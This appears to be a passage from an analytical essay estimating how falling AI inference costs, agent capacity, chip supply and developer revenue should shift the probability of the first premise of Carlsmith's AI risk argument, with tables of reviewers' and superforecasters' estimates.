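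This is too optimistic for agents. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters and the stored record of the agent's work from memory, and it often spends longer fetching them than doing arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of the tokens agents use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, come from cached text.

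In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents, meaning continuously running sessions of a model, could run at once. They start from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, because it limits how many chips manufacturers can make. From projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027, they calculate how many Nvidia GB300 processors, or equivalents, could be built, then multiply by the number of agents one processor can run at once.

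Epoch AI estimates that 33 to 171 million agents could run at once on frontier models. The number depends heavily on the model. According to Stewart, the same hardware could run 30 to 60 million agents on Claude Fable 5 and 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the lowest and highest figures among five models.

An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, so 33 to 171 million agents would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million people with 40-hour jobs. But an agent may get less done in an hour than a person does. The Bun translation took at most 16,900 agent-hours (64 agents for 11 days), while Sumner estimated that it would have taken engineers roughly 6,000 hours. At 2.8 agent-hours per engineer-hour, 33 million agents would do the work of about 50 million engineers, provided there was that much work they could do.

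The number of agents could be lower because companies may not have enough finished data centres for all the chips, and they need some of the chips for training. Li and Bye also consider a case in which only 20% of the computing serves paying customers, which would leave about 7 to 34 million agents. They calculate that these agents would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. If the lower revenue figure goes with the lower number of agents, and the higher with the higher, an agent costs between $18 and $45 per hour of running.

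Customers may not want to spend that much. Li and Bye project that if the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. That would pay for a fifth to two-fifths of the capacity in their 20% case, so prices would have to fall or some chips would stand idle. A glut would make it cheaper to run many copies of an existing model but would make lenders less willing to finance the next model.

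Estimates of this kind are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an earlier attempt, estimated 7 million digital workers for a company like OpenAI, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. In April 2025, Dean forecast that by the end of 2027 the leading company could run about a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. That forecast assumes AI capabilities advance extremely fast.

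### A possible shortage

In the short term, there may be too little computing. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how many tokens the Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. These chips make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The answer depends on how much text the model has to take into account:

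| Input per request | Output per request | Total output per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens |
| 25,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens |
| 128,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 500 million tokens |

Output falls 40-fold for the longest requests, and agents that work for hours tend to make long ones. Epoch AI assumes that each user needs at least 35 tokens a second, so 500 million tokens a second would support about 14 million sessions at once.

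Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year. It estimates demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, growing roughly tenfold a year, so the ratio of demand to supply would nearly triple each year. Demand would overtake supply in under five months if demand started at 4 billion tokens a second and supply at 6 billion, but would take more than four years if they started at 200 million and 20 billion. For the longest requests, demand may already exceed supply.

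The demand figures are the weakest part of the analysis. Epoch AI bases the growth rate on total tokens processed by Google and by the whole industry, without knowing how many came from large models. Falling prices also caused some of the growth, so the rate doesn't show how fast demand would grow at a constant price.

Supply may have grown faster than Epoch AI expected. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the capacity of all AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. A Russian news article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports that when Epoch AI checked its calculations with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 produced only about half the predicted output. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow. Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of the H200, but Epoch AI expects the next chip, the VR200,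 to have only 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300.

In a chip shortage, the price of tokens from the largest models should rise. Customers with less valuable work would move to smaller models, which are quickly catching up with today's frontier. So the cost of using frontier models could rise while the price of any fixed level of capability kept falling. If an APS system needed the largest model of its day, the first copies would compete for chips with everyone else's most profitable work. That would limit their number for a while, but a shortage also means that plenty of customers are willing to pay.

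### What the payments show

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion a year in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Getting thousands of customers to keep paying for something useless is harder than tuning a model for a test, although some customers will still have misjudged what they are getting.

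The $105 billion is a run rate, which extrapolates recent revenue to a full year, and it relies partly on press reports. It also mixes two accounting methods. When customers buy tokens through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts everything they pay, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Anthropic's IPO filing should be more reliable than press reports, but US rules require an audit only of the full-year accounts in such a filing, so the half-year figures may be unaudited.

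Investors also cover part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic earned $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent $9.7 billion. Running models for customers cost about $2.7 billion, and computing for research and development cost $4.1 billion. On average, customers therefore paid more than it cost to serve them, while investors paid for much of the development. If investors withdrew, Anthropic could probably keep selling its existing models at similar prices, but it would have to develop new ones more slowly.

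Technology companies also use agents heavily. Stewart notes that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is rising rapidly. According to Epoch AI's article on the compute crunch, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and Apple reportedly lets some engineers use up to $300 worth of tokens a day. If an engineer's time costs $120 an hour, $300 worth of tokens is worth buying if it saves at least two and a half hours.

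A developer that is short of chips gives up revenue when it uses its own models heavily, because it could sell the same computing to customers. But employees don't pay for their own tokens and may spend them on work that isn't worth the price. A generous token allowance shows that managers expect a benefit, but it doesn't measure the actual benefit.

### If an APS system needs more computing

The systems that earn this revenue are not known to meet Carlsmith's definition. You and Bye attribute much of the growth in 2026 to coding agents, and a coding agent can be worth paying for even if it can't outperform the best engineers or plan without direction. A system that could do both might need much more computing per copy, though customers would presumably pay more for it.

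Suppose an advanced planning AI needed 1,000 times as much hardware as an agent running on Claude Fable 5. The memory shipped through 2027 would be enough for 30,000 to 60,000 copies instead of 30 to 60 million. If an ordinary agent costs $45 an hour, one copy would cost $45,000 an hour, or about $390 million a year running continuously. A rich government could pay for dozens of copies, but 30,000 would cost about $12 trillion a year. If capacity kept growing 3.4-fold a year, the world would have enough chips for tens of millions of copies about six years after 2027.

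The factor of 1,000 is only an illustration, and the true factor could be much smaller. If better training alone turned a model of today's size into an APS system, that system would need little more computing power than current agents do, and the chips shipped through 2027 could run tens of millions of copies.

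## How far should cost evidence move the probability of the premise?

Premise 1 makes two claims, so we can write its probability as a product:

P(premise 1) = P(possible) × P(feasible, given possible).

P(possible) is the chance that by 2070 people know how to build an APS system, whatever it costs. P(feasible, given possible) is the chance that, if they know how, somebody can afford to build and run one. Carlsmith gives only the product, so any split of his 65% is invented. Suppose the factors are 0.72 and 0.9, which multiply to about 0.65. Evidence that removed all doubt about cost would then raise the premise's probability to 72%. If his other five numbers stayed the same, the overall risk would rise from 5.1% to 5.7%.

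That change is small compared with how much the original estimate varies. Carlsmith writes that his central figure moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations are on his mind.

Other splits of the same 65% leave more or less room for cost evidence:

| P(possible) | P(feasible, given possible) | Gain if all doubt about cost disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.0 | 0 points |
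| 0.72 | 0.9 | 7 points |
| 0.81 | 0.8 | 16 points |
| 0.93 | 0.7 | 28 points |

The right row depends partly on what counts as knowing how. If researchers knew a working method that required more computing power than the whole world economy could buy, an APS system would be possible on the definition above, and cost would be the only obstacle. Anyone who thinks we already know such a method in outline should put P(possible) near 1 and attribute nearly all their doubt to cost. Cotra's model comes close to this view, but it concerns the cost of training, and figures for cost per solved task are little help in estimating that.

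Splitting a premise can also distort the estimate of its probability. Carlsmith warns that people may be reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the overall probability. Someone who would give premise 1 65% might give its two parts 75% and 80%, which multiply to 60%, without having learned anything new.

Cost evidence rarely removes all doubt. If someone starts with a 90% probability that APS systems become affordable, the odds are 9 to 1. A finding that is three times as likely if the systems become affordable as if they don't raises those odds to 27 to 1, or 96%, and the probability of the premise rises from 65% to 69%. An equally strong finding in the other direction cuts the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%, and the probability of the premise falls to 54%. So for someone who starts out fairly confident that the systems will be affordable,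 evidence against affordability should move the probability of the premise more than twice as far as equally strong evidence for it.

### Near and distant deadlines

If somebody demonstrates an APS system that costs 1,000 times the affordable price, the waiting-time formula gives 10 years until it becomes affordable if prices halve each year, 4.3 years if they fall fivefold each year, and 3 years if they fall tenfold. The middle column below shows the resulting probabilities if the three rates are equally likely. The last column adds a 10% chance, at each rate, that prices stop falling before the system becomes affordable.

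| Time since the demonstration | Affordable, if prices keep falling | Affordable, with a 10% chance of an early stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0% | 0% |
| 4 years | 33% | 30% |
| 5 years | 67% | 60% |
| 10 years | 100% | 90% |
| 40 years | 100% | 90% |

If new data rule out the slowest rate and leave the other two equally likely, the chance of an affordable system within five years rises from 60% to 90%. The chances within ten and forty years stay at 90%, because even the slowest rate was fast enough to meet those deadlines.

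After ten years, the only remaining doubt is whether prices stop falling. Measured price falls of 5- to 13-fold a year are much better evidence of how fast prices fall than of whether they will stop, since they cover only a few years of language models. A slowdown alone wouldn't keep a system from becoming affordable by a distant deadline. If algorithms stopped improving and only hardware kept getting cheaper, at 1.43-fold a year, a system demonstrated before 2051 would still be affordable by 2070.

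The table counts from the demonstration, though, while the premise has a calendar deadline. A system first demonstrated in 2066 has only four years left. To see how much this matters, suppose that the first demonstration comes at some point between 2030 and the deadline, with every date equally likely, and keep the other assumptions. Then compare the result with what we would get if we learned that prices fall tenfold a year, with the 10% chance of a stop still in place:

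| Chance that the system is affordable by the deadline | Deadline 2040 | Deadline 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Three rates equally likely | 38% | 77% |
| Tenfold fall | 63% | 83% |
| Gain from learning the rate | 25 points | 6 points |

Because P(possible) is 0.72, the 6-point change for 2070 moves the probability of the premise by a little over 4 points. The assumptions also overstate the role of cost, because they give every APS system an overrun of 1,000 when some might be affordable from the start.

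Cost evidence therefore matters much more for forecasts of the next ten or fifteen years than for Carlsmith's premise. Because the premise has a deadline of 2070, its probability depends almost entirely on whether, and how early, anyone learns to build such a system.

### Mistakes that move the number too far

Gemini 3.1 Pro solves ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for 52 cents each, but this is weak evidence that APS systems will be affordable, because the price per puzzle would probably have fallen sharply even if APS systems were always going to be expensive. Suppose the chance of such a fall was 95% if APS systems eventually become affordable and 80% if they never do. Then P(feasible, given possible) should rise from 0.9 to about 0.914.

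A puzzle is also a single short task, while much of the work in the definition of an APS system is done by organisations. Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy, makes this point in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the reviewers' questionnaire. His example is the continued development of the International Space Station, which has involved thousands of people with different skills and many pieces of software. He expects AI systems that automate such work to be modular as well. The buyer would pay for every module and for the text that the modules send each other.

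The opposite mistake is to treat an expensive first success as proof of infeasibility. o3-preview's best score cost $4,560 a puzzle, and fourteen months later a better score cost less than $5 a puzzle. Demonstrating an APS system would also be good evidence for the premise at almost any price, because it would show that such a system is possible. If a laboratory demonstrated one tomorrow at $5 million per researcher-year, P(possible) would go to 1. Even if that cost cut P(feasible, given possible) from 0.9 to 0.75, the probability of the premise would rise from 65% to 75%.

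Falling prices can't make a task affordable if no system can do it. The agents that failed to write publishable machine learning papers had more than half of their inference budget left. Someone who argues that AI researchers will be affordable in three years because prices fall tenfold a year is assuming that a system can already do a researcher's job at 1,000 times an affordable price. The formula gives only the time a task takes to become affordable after a system has first done it.

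Cheaper computation could make new abilities arrive sooner, because a developer with a fixed budget can run more experiments and generate more training data. This effect is hard to estimate, but it belongs under P(possible), so we can't assign all evidence about cost to the second factor.

The last mistake is to count the same low price under both premise 1 and premise 2. Suppose someone raises the probability of premise 1 from 65% to 72% because prices are falling. If they also raise premise 2 from 80% to 88%, because cheap systems will attract more buyers, the overall risk is 6.3% instead of 5.7%. But Carlsmith's 80% already assumes premise 1, so if that premise means "cheaper than people", a low price is no reason to raise the 80%.

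Evidence about how the cost of APS systems compares with that of specialised tools belongs under premise 2. A general fall in token prices makes both cheaper in the same proportion, so it is not evidence of this kind. A finding that one planning agent needs far fewer or far more tokens than a set of tools for the same work could change the incentives.

Carlsmith's appendix has a shorter version of the argument that leaves out the incentives premise. It gives 65% to premise 1, 35% to the claim that safe APS systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, and 20% to a resulting catastrophe. The product is about 5%, as in the long version. He lowers the second figure from 40% to 35% because, without strong incentives, an unsafe system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy. Price can therefore still affect two of the estimates in the short version, through feasibility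 and through attractiveness, but there are fewer premises where its effect could go unnoticed.

### The update under each reading

Take an APS system that costs 1,000 times a researcher's $250,000, or $250 million for a year of research. Whether that counts as an overrun of 1,000 depends on the buyer. If somebody will pay *m* times the human wage, the overrun is only 1,000/*m*:

| The buyer will pay | Overrun | Wait if prices halve yearly | Wait at a fivefold fall | Wait at a tenfold fall |
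|---|---|---|---|---|
| the human wage | 1,000 | 10 years | 4.3 years | 3 years |
| 10 times the wage | 100 | 6.6 years | 2.9 years | 2 years |
| 100 times the wage | 10 | 3.3 years | 1.4 years | 1 year |
| 1,000 times the wage | 1 | none | none | none |

If the feasibility clause requires only that some buyer exists, the bottom rows are the ones that matter. A rich government could pay $250 million a year for research that it thought would decide a war. Aschenbrenner (2021), answering the same questionnaire as Garfinkel in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, found it plausible that explosive AI-driven economic growth would require APS systems. A buyer who believed that would weigh the price against a share of the growth, and the wage would hardly matter. Carlsmith also allows that somebody might develop such a system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. On this reading,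 P(feasible, given possible) was perhaps 0.97 before any of the cost evidence, which can therefore add at most 2 percentage points to the probability of the premise.

Cost evidence matters most if the clause means "cheaper than people". In 2021, someone might have put the probability of that clause at 0.7. Since then, prices have fallen, and the Bun translation was done for about a fifth of the estimated human cost, which could justify raising the figure to about 0.85. With P(possible) at 0.72, the probability of the premise would rise from 50% to 61%. These are rough guesses, but a figure much higher than 0.85 would neglect the cost of human checking, which cheaper tokens don't reduce.

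If many copies have to run, the wage matters less than the total cost. A hundred thousand copies at $250 million each would cost $25 trillion a year. Bringing that down to $500 billion requires a 50-fold drop in price, which takes 5.6 years if prices halve annually and 1.7 years if they fall tenfold a year. A price cut that comes from a thinner provider margin doesn't make more copies possible, because each copy still occupies the same chips. Only savings from smaller models, fewer tokens or more efficient software let the same hardware run more copies. On this reading, a cut like the one for GPT-5.6 Luna deserves less weight than its size suggests, because OpenAI's reported savings only partly explain it.

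Falling inference costs matter least if the clause is about training. In a reply to Aschenbrenner, who had argued that governments could stop a dangerous system by cutting off its computing power, Carlsmith wrote that the biggest computing costs are in training rather than inference. If he had put a separate number on cost, it would probably have reflected doubts mostly about training. Cheap inference helps pay for training only indirectly, by bringing in customers whose payments fund the next training run.

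If premise 1 is read literally, as requiring only affordable training and at least one buyer, figures for cost per solved task should move Carlsmith's 65% probability for it by one or two percentage points.

### What others gave premise 1

Twelve of the reviewers' probabilities for premise 1 are public:

| Reviewer | Premise 1 |
|---|---|
| David Wallace | 10% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% |
| Garfinkel | 30% |
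| Christian Tarsney | 55% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% |
| David Thorstad | 75% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% |
| Nate Soares | 85% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% |

The median is 70%, close to Carlsmith's own number. Published summaries of the twelve reviewers' main objections include nothing about the price of training or running an APS system. The closest to an economic argument is the anonymous engineer's suggestion that demand for machine learning might slow, and that reviewer still gave 90%.

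Aschenbrenner explains his 25% by the difficulty of long-range planning, which he thought much harder than human-level language modeling. Garfinkel wrote "30%" and gave no reason beside it. If someone's doubts are all about what AI can learn to do, cheaper tokens shouldn't change their mind. Even if Aschenbrenner's 25% included a 10% reduction for cost (0.28 times 0.9), removing it would add only 3 points. Agents now complete much longer tasks than they could in 2021, which would give him more reason to reconsider.

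Thorstad put premise 1 at 75%, even though he put the overall risk at 0.00002%, the lowest exact figure among the twelve. Soares put the overall risk above 77%, but he and Thorstad are only 10 points apart on premise 1. They disagree almost entirely about what happens after somebody can build and afford an APS system.

The superforecasters disagreed more. When 21 of them worked alone in September 2022, their answers for premise 1 ranged from 5% to 91.5%, with a median of 67.5%. The aggregate of 80% dates from May 2023, after they had debated the questions and other superforecasters had joined.

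In a 2021 exchange with Carlsmith, Kokotajlo also put the chance that somebody would make APS systems by 2035 at 60%, and thought anything below 30% unreasonable. News about how fast prices are falling could shift that forecast noticeably but should barely move his 77% for 2070.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) reason from cost in their well-known forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They define their target as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks "at human cost or less", which they stress is a much higher bar than "expensive superhuman AGI". They multiply the probabilities of a chain of necessary steps, including inference costs falling below $25 an hour for the equivalent of a human worker, cheap and capable robots, and a massive expansion of chip and power production. They give a 60% probability to the necessary algorithms being developed in time, so the remaining steps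 together must have a probability below 2%.

Their result is hard to compare with 65% because the deadline is 27 years earlier and the system has to do nearly everything, rather than some powerful tasks, while matching human costs. The superforecasters gave 12% for AGI by 2043, using a definition that had no cost condition as far as Carlsmith reports. The $25 threshold no longer looks remote for some kinds of work, since the Bun translation came to $27.50 per engineer-hour, though that was a single, unusually well-specified project with an expert in charge.

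One critic of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that superhuman AGI could threaten an existential catastrophe even if it were expensive, in which case the calculation shouldn't include the $25 and cheap-robot conditions. Another argued that the steps tend to occur together. A world that builds vastly more chips and power plants will probably also have cheaper inference, so multiplying the steps as if they were independent makes the combined probability too low.
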